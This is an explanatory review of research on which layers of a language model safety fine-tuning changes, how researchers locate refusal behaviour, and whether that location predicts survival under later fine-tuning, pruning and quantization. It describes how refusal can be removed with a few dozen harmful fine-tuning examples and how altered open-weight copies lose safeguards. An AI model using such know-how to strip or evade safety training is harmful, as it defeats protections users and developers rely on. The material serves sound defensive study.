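# Which layers safety fine-tuning changes, and whether that predicts how well it lasts

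## Safety fine-tuning, layers and the two meanings of depth

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model, after pretraining, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The developer tests the model before releasing it, but many people then use a copy that someone has compressed to fit on a laptop or trained further for a special task. The practical question is whether that copy still refuses the same requests.

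Often nobody has checked whether a chat model's safety behaviour survives changes made after the developer evaluated it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies of the model the developer evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command, and that users trust their refusals without checking them. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe developers adapting such models to legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages. Access to the weights also makes safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall a released model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model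 Risk Management*, list fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging among the changes that can impair safety. They found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of whether such changes do so.

Knowing where safety training acts inside a model might make such failures predictable. If refusal depended on a few layers, an engineer could avoid deleting them or keep them fixed during later training. Whether this works depends on what a layer does and how each kind of change affects it.

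### From prompt to reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. The layers share a design but have different weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and its Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two main parts. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, attention draws on the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on the current token's vector alone. Attention can therefore bring information from the prompt to the place where the reply begins, and the MLP can transform what arrives there.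 *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the MLP add. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

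Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information that enters at layer 10 can still reach layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it. The same weights process every token, so a change to layer 10 can affect both how the model represents the prompt and how it generates the hundredth word of its reply.

### Learning to refuse, and what comes afterwards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a model with no further training often complies with harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version, which had safety training, produced none.

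Safety fine-tuning usually combines two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good replies, including refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the example reply, given the request and the reply's earlier tokens.

Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which replies are better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of replies. It makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model's probabilities.

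None of these methods specifies which layers to change. The training signal depends only on the model's output, and the algorithm works backwards from that signal to adjust weights throughout the network. If the changes are concentrated in certain layers, that is a by-product of training that researchers have to find by measurement.

Later fine-tuning applies the same training process to new data. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as summaries or mathematics problems. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen such examples can be enough to remove refusal. Earlier studies reviewed in *RefusalGuard* (2026) report that benign data can also weaken refusal.

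Much of this training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the altered model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

Layer pruning deletes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) chose which layers to delete by comparing the vector that enters each layer with the vector that leaves it. Layers that barely change the vector's direction get low scores and are deleted first. Engineers often follow pruning with a short round of fine-tuning, called healing, to recover lost abilities.

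Quantization keeps every layer but stores the weights less precisely. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values. In the default format that Kaya tested, groups of 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The quantized model is about a quarter of the original's size, but nearly every weight has a small rounding error.

How the location of safety training's changes matters depends on the type of alteration. Pruning removes everything in the chosen layers, so the choice of layers matters. Quantization slightly disturbs the whole network. Fine-tuning searches for the change to the available weights that best fits the new data, and that change need not be in the same place as the changes from safety training.

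### Layer depth and token depth

Researchers use "shallow" and "deep" for two unrelated things.

Layer depth is a layer's position between the model's input and output. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* is about this kind of depth, and identifies a small run of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these are layers 6 to 12. Because models differ in their number of layers, Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, gives depth as a fraction, $\ell/L$, where $\ell$ is the layer's number and $L$ is the total number of layers. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way through a 16-layer model but a quarter of the way through a 48-layer one.

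Token depth is how far into a reply safety training has changed the model's predictions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and they argue that safety training mostly changes these first few tokens. A model trained in this way may refuse reliably when it generates its own opening, but still continue a harmful answer if the first words are supplied.

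Depth in layers and depth in tokens can vary independently, because a model uses all its layers to produce every token, including the first. Training could alter all 32 layers of a model and affect only the opening words of its replies, or alter one middle layer and change predictions two hundred tokens in.

Papers use "shallow" for both meanings of depth. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), "shallow alignment" means training that mainly changes early tokens, while in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), "shallow layers" are layers 0 to 6 of a 26-layer model. Qi and colleagues mention a third possible meaning, in which safety is deep if it survives adaptation. That would make "deep safety lasts longer" true by definition, so it is better to use a separate term for survival.

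### Durability and how to score it

Durability is how much refusal of harmful requests survives a stated change to the model, so a claim about durability has to specify the kind of change and its size, or dose. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5 to 100 harmful examples while holding its first 18 layers fixed. Refusal held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25, so calling that model "durable" or "fragile" is meaningless without the number of examples.

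Doses are hard to compare even within one kind of change. Casper and colleagues point out that studies measure tampering in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort. For pruning, the natural measure is how many layers were removed and which ones. Bits per weight doesn't fully describe a dose of quantization, because Kaya found that two builds of the same model with equal bits per weight behaved differently. A quantization result therefore applies only to the build tested.

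Measuring durability also requires a baseline. Lee and colleagues left out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16 to 18% of their harmful test prompts before any attack, so there was little refusal for an attack to remove. Kaya compares each altered model with its original on the same prompts and measures the change in the overall rate. Individual replies are too unstable to serve as evidence, because storing weights at 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, with no clear change in the overall rate.

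Studies report three main quantities. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests the model declines. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests it helps with. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines, and it matters because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Test sets such as XSTest therefore include safe questions that sound dangerous.

Dhoka and colleagues score models by averaging the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on safe ones. A model that always refuses gets 0.5, as does one that never refuses, so the raw score makes losses look smaller than they are. After pruning, Llama-3.2-1B kept 75% of its raw score but only 39% of the part above 0.5.

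The simplest way to detect refusal is to search for stock phrases. Dhoka and colleagues look for 27 of them in the first 300 characters of a reply. *INSEP* (2026) describes a version with 23 phrases and 150 characters, though it uses a language model to judge over-refusal. Phrase matching misses refusals in unusual wording, and it wrongly counts as refusals replies that apologize but then give the instructions.

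Judges that read the whole reply avoid some of these errors, but they need rules for the cases in between. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by usable harmful content as compliance, and an on-topic reply without the usable details as refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), refusal and unsafe compliance are separate labels, and one reply can receive both. StrongREJECT, a scoring method that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses, also grades quality:

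$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

Refusal is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague and unconvincing attempt at a harmful answer can therefore score zero, the same as a refusal.

A fall in refusals does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes replies that seem cooperative but are too vague to act on, or that steer towards something safer. Such replies are common enough to affect results. Lee and colleagues compared a phrase-based refusal check with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 91,090 replies to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on 9,653 replies, and in 92% of those cases the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

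A model that has lost layers may also produce nonsense. *INSEP* has its judge assess separately whether a reply is coherent, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) has an "unclear" category for empty, off-topic or garbled text. Without such a check, a broken model can look safe or compliant, depending on the scorer.

Automated judges also disagree with people. In one set of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's automated judge rated 21.1% as harmful, while human labelling put the figure at 38.3%. Many of the replies had hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. A difference between two models scored by the same method is usually better evidence than a difference between rates from two studies.

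### Three claims about location and durability

The hope that location can guide protection rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Safety training occupies identifiable layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* points to the middle of the network, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) to MLP weights and mid-network blocks. To support the claim, a study has to show that interfering with those layers affects refusal more than interfering with a similar number elsewhere.
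2. The location of those layers predicts durability. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a defence on this basis, which holds the safety layers fixed during later fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues question the step from finding a place to defending it. They cite earlier work on factual knowledge, in which the layer where researchers traced a fact was not the best layer at which to edit it.
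3. Spreading safety deeper makes it last. Qi and colleagues mean further into the reply. Other proposals involve more layers, or more of the individual units within them, called neurons. In *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026), deleting 183 neurons was enough to push the original model's refusal down to a set threshold, while a model retrained to spread refusal out lost 8,004 before reaching it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, pursue a similar aim by removing important neurons during training, so that other parts of the model take over.

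The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Refusal might depend on the middle layers of a released model, and later fine-tuning might still defeat it by changing the layers above them. The third claim needs a separate test for each meaning of "deeper" and each kind of alteration, since a model that still refuses after losing thousands of neurons could stop refusing after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples.

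## How researchers locate a change inside a model

To test whether safety training affects identifiable layers, researchers need a way to locate its effects inside the model. Some methods compare two versions of a model, such as those before and after fine-tuning. Others alter one version and record how its replies change. These two approaches can identify different layers in the same model.

### A three-layer example

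A toy model with one weight per layer ($a$, $b$ and $c$) shows how this happens. For a harmful request, layer 1 produces a harm signal, $d = a$. Layer 2 turns it into a refusal signal, $r = b \cdot d$, and layer 3 computes a score, $c \cdot r - 1$. The model refuses if the score is above zero. For a harmless request, the harm signal is 0, so the score is −1 and the model answers.

| | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Relative change |
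|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weight, $a$ | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Layer 2 weight, $b$ | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Layer 3 weight, $c$ | 1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Score on a harmful request | 1 | −0.01 | |

Fine-tuning has removed the refusal, and the largest change is in layer 2. Suppose a researcher runs the fine-tuned model but replaces the signal after layer 1 with the aligned model's value, $d = 1$. The score becomes $1.1 \times 1 \times 1 - 1 = 0.1$, and the model refuses again, although the weight in layer 2 is still half what it was.

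### Comparing weights

The simplest measure is the relative weight change:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

Here $W$ is a layer's weights before training and $\Delta W$ is the change from training. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by $\|W\|$ makes layers with large and small weights comparable. For LoRA, $\Delta W$ is the product $BA$.

This ratio needs no prompts and little compute, but it gives only the size of a change. In the toy model, $a$ and $c$ both changed by 10%, yet the change in $a$ weakened refusal and the change in $c$ strengthened it. Billa used the ratio to give every layer the same relative update, but notes that this does not equalize the effect on the model's behavior.

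### Comparing representations

A second approach runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the vectors at a chosen layer. With $n$ inputs and $p$ numbers per vector, the results form two $n \times p$ matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with each column shifted to average zero. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

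$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the same norm as before. CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each version of the model, then compares the two patterns of similarity. A value of 1 means the patterns match, so researchers report change as $1 - \text{CKA}$.

Procrustes distance first scales both matrices to norm 1. It then finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one as close as possible to the other:

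$$\Delta_P = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|X - YR\|_F$$

It runs from 0, for identical up to rotation, to $\sqrt{2}$, for essentially unrelated.

CKA can miss changes that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components, or patterns of variation, from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance, another measure, detected the change after they had deleted about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

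*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA and Procrustes both depend on the singular values $s_i$ of the matrix that relates $X$ to $Y$, which give the strength of each shared pattern. CKA adds up $s_i^2$ and Procrustes adds up $s_i$, which helps explain the difference between them. A pattern of strength 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the Procrustes sum but only 0.01 to CKA's. If refusal depends on a direction that accounts for little of the variation between prompts, that direction can change a lot with little effect on CKA.

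Fine-tuning the toy model reduced $r$ from 2 to 0.9 on harmful requests and left it at 0 on harmless ones. This only rescales $r$, so CKA stays at 1, Procrustes distance stays at 0, and neither measure detects the change. Ignoring scale and rotation makes sense for networks trained separately, which can store the same information in different neurons. It is riskier when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy, because the later layers still depend on signals having a particular direction and strength.

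Sample size can also distort CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two sets of unrelated random vectors, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. In so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each sample resembles only itself, and that pattern is the same in both sets. A corrected formula gave 0.001. Safety studies often use a few hundred prompts on models with thousands of dimensions, so they need the correction.

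Even a corrected score needs a baseline, because unrelated models can score about as high as related ones. Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.69 among seven language models that were not derived from one another. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against an unrelated model and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

A low CKA score does not prove that a model's behaviour has changed. Moving a single example in one of two identical representations can push their CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that behaved very similarly even though they were trained to have low CKA with each other.

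*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two representations with the same information about the input can support the same predictions, though representations can also support the same predictions without containing the same information. The proof assumes that whatever reads the representation can adapt to it. The upper layers of a given model cannot adapt this way, so the same information can still lead to a different reply.

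Any map of representation change by depth has two further limits. The residual stream carries changes upwards, so a large shift at layer 30 may have started in a much lower layer. The result also depends on the inputs. Billa used 290 mathematical and relational items and checked the pattern on Wikipedia sentences, but neither set tests how the model represents harmful requests.

### Reading information with a probe

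A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer's vector and predicts a label, such as "harmful", if the sum is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled prompts and test the probe on others. High accuracy means the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use that information, and it may not come from safety training.

Lee and colleagues trained probes on intact models and applied them unchanged to copies that no longer refused after harmful fine-tuning. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was still between 0.892 and 0.997.

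Those figures are less impressive when compared with two baselines. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored 0.834 to 0.846. Base models with no safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. Most of what the probe detected was already present after pretraining, so a successful probe at layer 12 is weak evidence that safety training changed layer 12.

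AUROC also measures only how prompts are ranked. In the toy model, a probe on $r$ might have a threshold of 1, halfway between the aligned model's values for harmless and harmful requests. After fine-tuning, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, 0.9 against 0, but the probe labels every request harmless. Lee and colleagues found a similar shift in real models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across six models, but accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 measurements.

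### Replacing a model's internal state

Activation patching tests cause and effect. A researcher runs two versions on the same prompt, copies the vector at one layer from the first (the donor) into the second (the recipient), and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measure the result with a margin $m$: the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token, where the reply begins. The effect of patching layer $\ell$ is the fraction of the gap that it closes:

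$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

In the toy model, patching after layer 1 raises the score from −0.01 to 0.1, which closes only 11% of the gap to the aligned model's score of 1. The same patch is a complete success when measured by whether the model refuses. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Nanda, which found that conclusions from patching depend heavily on the choice of metric.

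Patching the last layer reveals little about where a change lies. After that layer the model only has to convert the vector into token scores, so the patch supplies an almost finished answer and would restore most of the refusal margin wherever the damage was. Lee and colleagues use the last-layer patch as a ceiling for this reason. Guo and colleagues patched the last layer from an aligned model into a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, and restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusals. Their finding that patches at earlier layers restored less is better evidence, and suggests that the altered upper layers do contribute.

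Lee and colleagues patch at every token of the prompt and the reply and count refusals in the finished text. As controls, they patch a model with its own state, which should change nothing, and with the state from an unrelated harmless prompt, which should not restore refusal. They report the shallowest measured layer at which patching recovers at least half the ceiling.

A patch at layer 15 replaces the combined output of all layers through 15. If the patch restores refusal, the layers above can still produce a refusal when they receive an intact signal. The change could be in the weights of any layer through 15, not just layer 15 itself.

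### Transplanting weights

Weight transplants test more directly which weights are responsible for a behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* describes copying chosen matrices from an aligned model into an unaligned model with the same architecture, then counting refusals. The copied matrices can be all the attention weights, all the MLP weights or a block of four neighbouring layers. To test combinations, the study starts with the unaligned model, copies in whichever MLP block raises refusals most, and repeats.

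The main test sets contain at most 30 harmful prompts each, so one prompt changes a result by at least 3.3 percentage points. The prompts were all chosen because the aligned model refused them and the unaligned one complied. This makes differences between hybrids easy to see, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often a hybrid refuses in general.

The study's aligned Llama model was trained from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the model it was paired with is listed as plain Llama-3.1-8B. The transplanted weights may therefore reflect general instruction training as well as safety training.

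A transplanted layer can also fail because its new neighbours give it inputs unlike those it was trained on, even if it matters for refusal in its original model. The effects of transplants don't simply add up, either. In the toy model, copying the aligned $a$ and $b$ into the fine-tuned model raises the score to 1.2, but copying $c$ as well lowers it to 1. In the study, adding extra aligned blocks also sometimes reduced refusal.

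### Disturbing one layer at a time

Researchers can also damage a working model by skipping a layer, setting its output to zero or adding noise, and then check whether the model still refuses. Skipping layer $\ell$ leaves the residual stream unchanged, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. *Localizing Safety Alignment* mentions work by Zhao and colleagues (2024) that used layer-wise pruning to identify safety layers.

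If disturbing a layer reduces refusals, the rest of the network cannot make up for the change to that layer. General damage to the model can cause the same drop, so researchers also need to test harmless prompts and check that the model still writes coherent text. The test can also miss redundant layers. If either of two layers is enough to produce a refusal, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant.

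In the toy model, this method gives the same result for every layer. Halving any one of the aligned weights lowers the score to exactly 0, and the model stops refusing. All three layers are equally necessary, even though fine-tuning changed one five times as much as the others.

### Measuring sensitivity with Fisher sharpness

Fisher sharpness estimates how strongly a small change in a block of weights can alter the model's output. Guo and colleagues take each harmful prompt $x_i$ with a refusal $y_i$ and compute the gradient $g_i$ of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the block's weights. They then average over $N$ prompts:

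$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $\hat{F}$. For a small weight change $\delta$, the average squared change in log-probability is about $\delta^\top \hat{F} \delta$, so sharpness measures the effect of a change of a given size in the most damaging direction.

In the aligned toy model, the score changes by 2 for each unit of change in $a$ or $c$, and by 1 for each unit of change in $b$. Sharpness depends on the squares of these rates, so its ratio across $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 4:1:4, and $b$, the layer that changed most, is the least sensitive. This ranking applies to absolute changes, whereas a 1% change in any of the three weights has the same effect on the score.

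Sharpness also depends on how well the model already fits the refusals used to measure it. When a model gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the gradient and the sharpness are both close to zero. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers, and they interpret this as a flatter, more stable geometry. Some of the drop may have occurred only because the trained model already produced the refusals used in the measurement. Sharpness also describes only the effect of small weight changes, and fine-tuning can make large ones.

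### Finding a place and protecting it

"Where is refusal?" can mean four different things, and the toy model gives a different answer to each:

- **Where it changed:** mostly in layer 2, whose weight halved.
- **Where it can be read:** after layer 1 and everywhere above, since harmful and harmless requests give different signals throughout.
- **Where it can be restored:** after layer 1, by putting back the clean signal.
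- **Where it can be protected:** in no single layer. If a defender freezes $a$ at 1 and $c$ is again 1.1, training $b$ down to 0.9 brings the score back to −0.01. If the defender freezes $b$ at 2 instead, lowering $a$ and $c$ to 0.7 gives −0.02.

Research on factual knowledge found a similar gap in real models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens of the landmark's name cut this to 0.001. The researchers then put clean internal states back at different layers and measured how much of the probability returned:

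$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy prompt, clean state restored}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy prompt})$$

Next they changed each fact with ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers. Edits were no more successful at layers where tracing had shown a larger effect, although they should have been if tracing finds the best place to intervene. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

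ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little room to help. But tracing also helped little with other editing methods and with related tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think tracing helps show where a model carries a fact, but they object to using it to choose where to edit. They also object to treating a successful edit as proof of the fact's location, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

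Their experiments used short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they do not settle the question for refusal. Protecting refusal is also harder than editing a fact, because a defender has to block every combination of layers that later training could use to weaken it, whereas an editor needs only one layer where a change works.

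## Which layers carry refusal after safety training

Researchers have located refusal in real models anywhere from a fifth of the way up the network to the last few layers. Much of the disagreement arises because their methods measure different things, but the choice of model and prompts also matters.

### A contiguous band of safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* places the crucial layers in one unbroken band, which the researchers located in two stages. First, they looked for the depth at which a model starts to represent harmful and normal requests differently. To find it, they gave each model 100 harmful and 100 normal questions, recorded every layer's vector at the last token, and compared random pairs of vectors by cosine similarity. Some pairs came from two normal questions, and others from one normal and one harmful question.

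In the first few layers, the average angle between a normal and a harmful question is about the same as the angle between two normal ones. In later layers, the first angle becomes larger. The gap widens quickly for several layers and then levels off. The layers where it widens give a first estimate of the band.

In the second stage, the researchers refined the estimate by multiplying all the weights in a run of layers by a constant $\alpha$. They then counted how many of 731 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refused. They assumed that an $\alpha$ above 1 strengthens the safety layers and so increases refusals. They extended the run one layer at a time. Refusals should rise while the added layers are safety layers and then fall, so the peak marks the last safety layer. With an $\alpha$ below 1, the lowest count marks it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct,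 they identified layers 6 to 12 as the safety layers.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both stages on four models. In the first stage, they used nine new sets of harmful questions, and the gap opened, widened and levelled off at about the same layers as before.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they tried phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human reader (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but neither method reproduced the reported number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat.

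The upper end of the band also changed with the prompts. When Li and colleagues added two more sets of 731 harmless questions, peaks appeared at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A contiguous band should produce one peak, in the same place each time. The evidence is therefore much stronger for where the band starts than for where it ends.

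Even the start only shows where harmful and normal questions become easy to tell apart. As with Lee and colleagues' probes, that separation may not come from safety training.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scaled one layer of Llama 3 at a time and found that layer 13 affected refusals most. To check this, the researchers used each layer's vectors to rank training examples by their likely damage to safety. Fine-tuning on layer 13's top 1,000 examples did the most damage on all three safety benchmarks. This is evidence that refusal depends on a layer just above the original band. However, the researchers started at layer 11 because they thought earlier layers lacked safety awareness, so they could not have identified any of layers 6 to 10.

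Other methods select individual weights, neurons or LoRA weights instead of whole layers. Li and colleagues ran three such methods with ten sets of harmful prompts each and measured how well the ten selections $S_i$ agreed:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

A score of 1 means the method chose the same components every time. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell sharply once the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests. The researchers conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region.

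This test is strict, because a component drops out of the intersection if a single prompt set misses it. The scores are still far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common, but one method's top 1% scored 0.28 to 0.29 in two Llama-2 chat models. The methods seem to find a common core of components, but which others they include depends on the prompts.

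### Transplanting refusal into another model

Weight transplants come closer to showing what safety training changed, because they combine weights from a model with safety training and a counterpart without it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* covers two such pairs. One is RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which each have 28 layers and a Qwen2 design. The models in the other pair each have 32 layers and a Llama design. The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts each hybrid refused on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

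| Weights copied from the aligned model | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. When the researchers repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful prompts, the MLP hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid, so the weights that restored refusal also caused over-refusal.

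Part of the MLP advantage may come from size. Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so copying the MLPs transfers much more of the aligned model than copying the attention weights. The comparison did not use equal numbers of weights.

Attention may still be important despite this result. Li and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that disabling a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, made harmful replies 16 times as common. A head can be necessary for refusal in an aligned model without being enough to produce it in another model.

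The evidence on depth is weaker. The researchers added four-layer MLP blocks one at a time and chose layers 8 to 11 in all six searches, one for each model pair and test set. In four searches, that block produced only one more refusal than the next best. In the other two it tied for the most refusals, and the researchers chose it because it gave more safe replies of other kinds. The models sampled their replies with some randomness, so a rerun could easily change a margin of one.

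In the larger test of the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 again restored the most refusals by a small margin, with 13 out of 100 compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. Copying both attention and MLP weights in five consecutive layers restored 8 refusals whether those layers came from the start, middle or end of the network.

The results for the two pairs agree on layers 8 to 11 but differ greatly on which half of the network matters more. In the Llama pair, the first half restored far more refusals than the second on two of the three test sets. In the Qwen pair, the second half restored at least as many as the first on all three, and in the larger test it restored 44 refusals compared with 24 for the first half.

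No single block accounts for most of the refusals in either pair. In the Llama pair, the best block restored 2 refusals on TwinPrompt, while all eight blocks together restored 21. Safety training seems to have made useful changes at many depths, most of which have little effect on their own.

Adding another aligned block reduced refusals at least once in five of the six searches. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with seven. The seventh block also raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 23 to 33.

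The same thing happened within layers 8 to 11. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone restored 5 refusals, while the whole block restored 3. On all three test sets, layers 8 and 9 together restored fewer refusals than layer 8 alone. Counts this small are noisy, but they give little reason to expect each layer to hold a fixed share of refusal.

### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version by patching activations. The test used 80 pairs of replies from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the one they preferred. For a prompt $x$ with preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected reply $y^-$, Chaudhury measured the model's preference as:

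$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury then copied one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model and measured the change in $\Delta \log p$. The largest effects came from a narrow group of middle layers, especially layer 8 of 16. Early and late layers had little effect.

The weak effect of patching the late layers is surprising, because a patch near the output normally supplies an almost finished answer. If such a patch barely changes $\Delta \log p$, the two models may have ranked these replies similarly before patching. The larger effect in the middle layers could then come partly from combining incompatible parts of the two models.

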